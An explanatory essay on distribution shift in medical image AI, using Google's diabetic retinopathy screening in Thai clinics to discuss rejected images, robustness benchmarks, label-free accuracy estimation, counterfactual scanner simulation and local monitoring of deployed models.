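Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' retinas and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system can in principle grade an image in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The fieldwork took eight months (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

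The model needed better images than the clinics could always supply. Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The system labeled some of these "ungradable" and gave no result. An MIT Technology Review article, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that it rejected more than a fifth of images. That is a press figure, but *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rate in India, where the system rejected 20.9% of a random sample of 4,537 photographs.

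The diagnoses themselves were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

Accuracy on accepted images leaves out the patients whose images were rejected. Suppose a system rejects the photographs of 20% of healthy patients and correctly clears 95% of the rest. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected photograph, 24 of every 100 healthy patients will get a referral, 20 because of image quality and four because of a false alarm. The overall specificity is then 76%, not 95%. Standard scores on ImageNet-C or Camelyon17 don't measure the effect of rejection, because the classifier has to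 label every image.

The rejection rate also depends on the system. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, the IDx-DR system could not analyse the images of 25.5% of 1,716 patients. RetCAD scored everyone who had an image, but flagged one or both eyes for exclusion in about 7% of patients.

### The type of each change

Specialists make the reference diagnosis from the photograph, so poor lighting is a covariate shift as long as they can still read the image. If blur hides the retina and the reference diagnosis comes from a later eye examination, the blur is a class-conditional shift.

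Whether an image is gradable is also a label, and people disagree about it. Beede notes that clinicians' judgements may vary with their equipment and experience. The graders in the Indian sample called 13.1% of the photographs ungradable, so the system rejected at least 351 photographs that the graders could read. This disagreement would be a concept shift if the system had learned a stricter rule than the clinics use. But Brant and colleagues explain that the threshold was deliberately set to give the diagnostic model clearer images, and that each institution could in principle change it. Much of the disagreement may therefore require changing the threshold rather than retraining the system.

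The researchers in Thailand also changed the referral rule during the study. At first, every patient with an ungradable image was to be referred. Later, eye specialists reviewed these images alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether to refer the patient. This change doesn't affect a model that grades retinopathy. But for a model that predicts who should be referred, the correct answer for the same photograph could change, so this is a documented case of concept drift.

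The system's own decisions caused two other changes. Nurses sometimes retook or edited a photograph that the system had rejected, so a rejection altered the next input. Successful screening also changes which patients come back. Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, simulated this with 5,738 Thai patients who had attended two screenings two years apart. They removed patients from the second screening if the system had detected sight-threatening disease at the first and specialists had confirmed it.

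| | First screening | Second screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,738 | 4,148 |
| Share with sight-threatening disease | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| Share of those cases that the system detected | 95% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 87% | 69% |

Label shift explains most of the fall in the last row. At the first screening's detection and false alarm rates, a prevalence of 5.1% would lower the share of correct positives to 72%. But label shift can't explain why the system detected a smaller share of cases. P(X|Y) had also changed, because the obvious cases were no longer in the group and the remaining cases were either ones the system had missed before or new, presumably subtler ones. (In one place the paper gives 11 missed cases at the second screening, which would mean no drop in detection, but its other figures imply about 21.) Another 921 patients left the comparison because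 of missing data or ungradable images, which may also have affected the mix of patients.

Limwattanayingyong and colleagues expect the remaining cases to get harder more quickly with a more sensitive system, because it leaves fewer easy ones behind. A hospital that saw detection fall from 95% to 90% might suspect a fault in the model, when the model was unchanged and detection fell because it had already found the easier cases.

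| Change | Formal type | Nearest image benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Poor light and blur | Covariate, or class-conditional if the retina is hidden | ImageNet-C, but with simulated corruptions and no option to reject |
| A new clinic or camera | Mostly the same, with some label shift | Camelyon17, but with balanced classes |
| More patients over 60 | Subpopulation | Worst-group tests, but on other groups |
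| A different standard for "ungradable" | Concept, if the rule itself differs | None; relabelled ImageNet is the closest |
| A new referral rule | Concept drift, for a model that predicts referrals | None |
| Nurses retake rejected photographs | Performative | None |
| Detected patients leave the programme | Performative, through label and class-conditional shift | None |

Patient age matters because the system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 in the Indian sample and 14.9% of those from younger people. About a third of that sample was over 60. If the share rose to 60%, the overall rejection rate would rise from 20.9% to about 25.5%, even if the rate within each age group stayed the same.

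One of the worst problems in Thailand was slow internet rather than a distribution shift. The system sent images to remote servers, so slow connections delayed the results. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

### Whether robustness carries over to another shift

Even the closest benchmarks match the clinics only in part, so their scores are useful only if robustness to one shift carries over to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard models, 86 with a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions included natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames, and synthetic shifts, such as image corruptions, altered styles and adversarial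 changes.

More accurate models usually do better under a shift as well, so a higher score on a shifted test set doesn't show that a model is more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model that is equally accurate on the standard set. They estimated β by fitting a straight line to the standard models, after rescaling both accuracies with the logit function, log(a/(1 − a)).

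The simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts, for example, that a model with 80% accuracy on the original images should reach about 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it reaches 71%, its effective robustness is the difference, 2.4 points. A model with 85% accuracy on the original images should reach 74.2%. If it scores 74%, it has no effective robustness, although it makes fewer mistakes on ImageNetV2 than the first model.

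Effective robustness can also mislead on its own, because a method can raise it by making the model worse on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a model's accuracy on shifted data. Models trained to withstand adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But among the ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points, so a user would have been better off with the ordinary network.

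Taori and colleagues found that, after accounting for ordinary accuracy, robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. Scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 can still rise together, because both tend to rise with ordinary accuracy.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were modest. Three of the best such models had effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. All of these models predate CLIP, so the figures are dated, but the distinction between accuracy and robustness still applies to newer models.

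In the Thai clinics, a model made robust to simulated blur may well perform better on blurred photographs, but the developer has little reason to expect it to do so on photographs from a new camera.

More encouragingly, Miller and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that ordinary and shifted accuracy have a strong linear relation on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on two WILDS datasets, FMoW and iWildCam. The two findings are compatible because ordinary accuracy is often a good guide to which model will do better after a shift, while few methods raise a model's shifted accuracy above what the linear relation predicts.

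The relation has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for Camelyon17, the dataset here that most resembles deployment at a new clinic. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend instead of a straight line. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its images scored close to chance, and scores rose steeply with accuracy above that point. The linear fit can also be poor when P(Y|X) changes, as Liu and colleagues found in tabular data. A hospital choosing between two retinal models therefore can't assume that the one with the higher published accuracy will do better on its own patients.

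### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. Average thresholded confidence, for example, starts with labelled images like those used in training. If the model classifies 90% of them correctly, the evaluator finds the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of them. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 80% of the new images, the predicted accuracy is 80%. Other methods compare the model's average confidence on the two sets of images, or measure how often different models agree.

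*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods ranked performance well on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies had mainly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts. So they work best on shifts that a developer can already simulate and measure with labels.

The comparison mostly scores methods on whether they rank performance correctly, because few of them estimate accuracy directly. A correct ranking can help a hospital choose among several models, but it doesn't show whether the chosen one is accurate enough. Yu and colleagues also classify the datasets by the cause of the shift, such as style, background, camera location or demographics, but none of their categories covers a change in the labelling rule. A new rule doesn't change the model's confidence, as in the earlier lung nodule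 example, so the predicted accuracy would stay the same too.

### Simulating another scanner

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, simulate a particular change more realistically than blurring or brightening can. They train a generator on medical images with recorded attributes, such as the scanner or the patient's sex. It works in three steps:

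1. It infers hidden variables that describe the patient's image, given the recorded attributes.
2. It replaces one attribute, for instance the scanner.
3. It rebuilds the image from the same hidden variables and the new attribute.

The altered image should look as if the same patient had been imaged on a different machine. It keeps the original label, which will be wrong if the change erases the signs of disease. ImageNet-C has the same weakness, since it also keeps the original labels.

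Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one scanner or from patients of one sex, then compared the simulated change in performance with the change on real images from the other scanner or sex. They did the same for breast density in mammograms from different scanners. The table shows how well the simulated and real changes agreed across classifiers and settings.

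| Shift | Correlation with the real change | Best simple perturbation | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, sex | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-ray, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | Weaker | 96% |

The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because it pools two settings. Performance fell in one and rose in the other, so a method that got only the two directions right could achieve a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures how well the 18 results were ranked, was only 0.49. The real comparison is also noisy, since the sets for the combined shift had between 54 and 83 pneumonia images each.

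The simulation predicted the size of a change less reliably. When chest X-ray classifiers moved to Philips scanners, its average error was 1.7 points of average precision, compared with at least 4.1 for simple perturbations. But for one mammography scanner, the Senograph 2000D, its error was 3.1 points, hardly better than the 3.3 of the best simple perturbation. For another, the Lorad Selenia, all the simple perturbations had smaller errors. A developer can use the method to identify scanners that are likely to cause trouble, but not to promise a hospital a particular accuracy.

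It also needs images from the new scanner, though not disease labels for them. The Thai clinics could have used it to compare cameras, but probably not to simulate bad lighting unless someone had recorded which photographs were taken in poor light. Stammel and colleagues matched the real groups by the proportion of each label, so their results don't cover changes in prevalence. The test also doesn't cover new labelling rules or the effects of the system's own decisions.

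### Checks for shifts that no benchmark covers

The most direct check is to label a random sample of local images and test the model on them, which measures the combined effect of every shift that has already occurred. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that several systems validated in India detected between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases and correctly cleared between 14.3% and 96.0% of the other patients. When systems differ this much, even a small sample can rule out an unsuitable one.

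If a model's accuracy on n random images is a, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n).

At 85% accuracy, 400 images give a margin of error of ±3.5 points, and halving it takes 1,600 images. The share of cases detected is harder to measure because only patients with the disease count toward it. In the Indian data, 400 photographs would include about 35 readable ones showing sight-threatening disease. If the system detected 90% of those, the margin would be about ±10 points. Reducing it to ±3.5 would take roughly 280 cases, or more than 3,000 photographs.

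To monitor Google's system, Brant and colleagues drew about 400 random images from all users once a quarter, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. That is at least 1,200 gradings a quarter, and the researchers call the process costly. They pooled several years of results from their largest partner, which gave them enough severe cases for a precise estimate (97.0% detected, with a 95% interval from 92.6% to 99.2%). But pooling can hide a recent decline. They also kept only the images on which the graders reached a consensus, which probably left out some of the hardest.

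A random sample shows that accuracy has fallen, but not whether the labelling rule has changed. To check the rule, the hospital can keep a fixed set of images and have specialists relabel it every year under the current guideline. Any systematic change in the labels comes from the rule or from the people applying it. With 400 images and three specialists, this adds 1,200 gradings a year. Some answers will change by chance, so the hospital should also have the specialists label part of the set twice in the same year to measure that variation. With labels from both periods, it could use a method such as DISDE to separate the effect of changed labels from that of unfamiliar images.

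Measuring a shift caused by the system's own decisions requires a group of cases that those decisions don't affect. One way to get such a group is to withhold the model's output in a random share of cases and handle them as before. The harm this causes depends on how good the old procedure was. In the Thai data, trained human graders detected 74% of sight-threatening cases at the first screening and the model detected 95%. Withholding the output for 5% of the 5,738 patients would affect about 287 people, 35 of them with the disease. The graders would miss about nine of those 35, compared with about two for the model. A hospital can avoid most of that harm by having specialists review every withheld case, as they did for all patients in the study by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, but the Thai programme lacks specialists.

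The unit of randomization also matters. If nurses have learned to retake any photograph that the system would reject, they will probably do so even for patients whose output is withheld, and a comparison between patients will miss this effect. Withholding the output from whole clinics would reveal it, but 11 clinics are few for this comparison because they already differ in lighting, equipment and patients.
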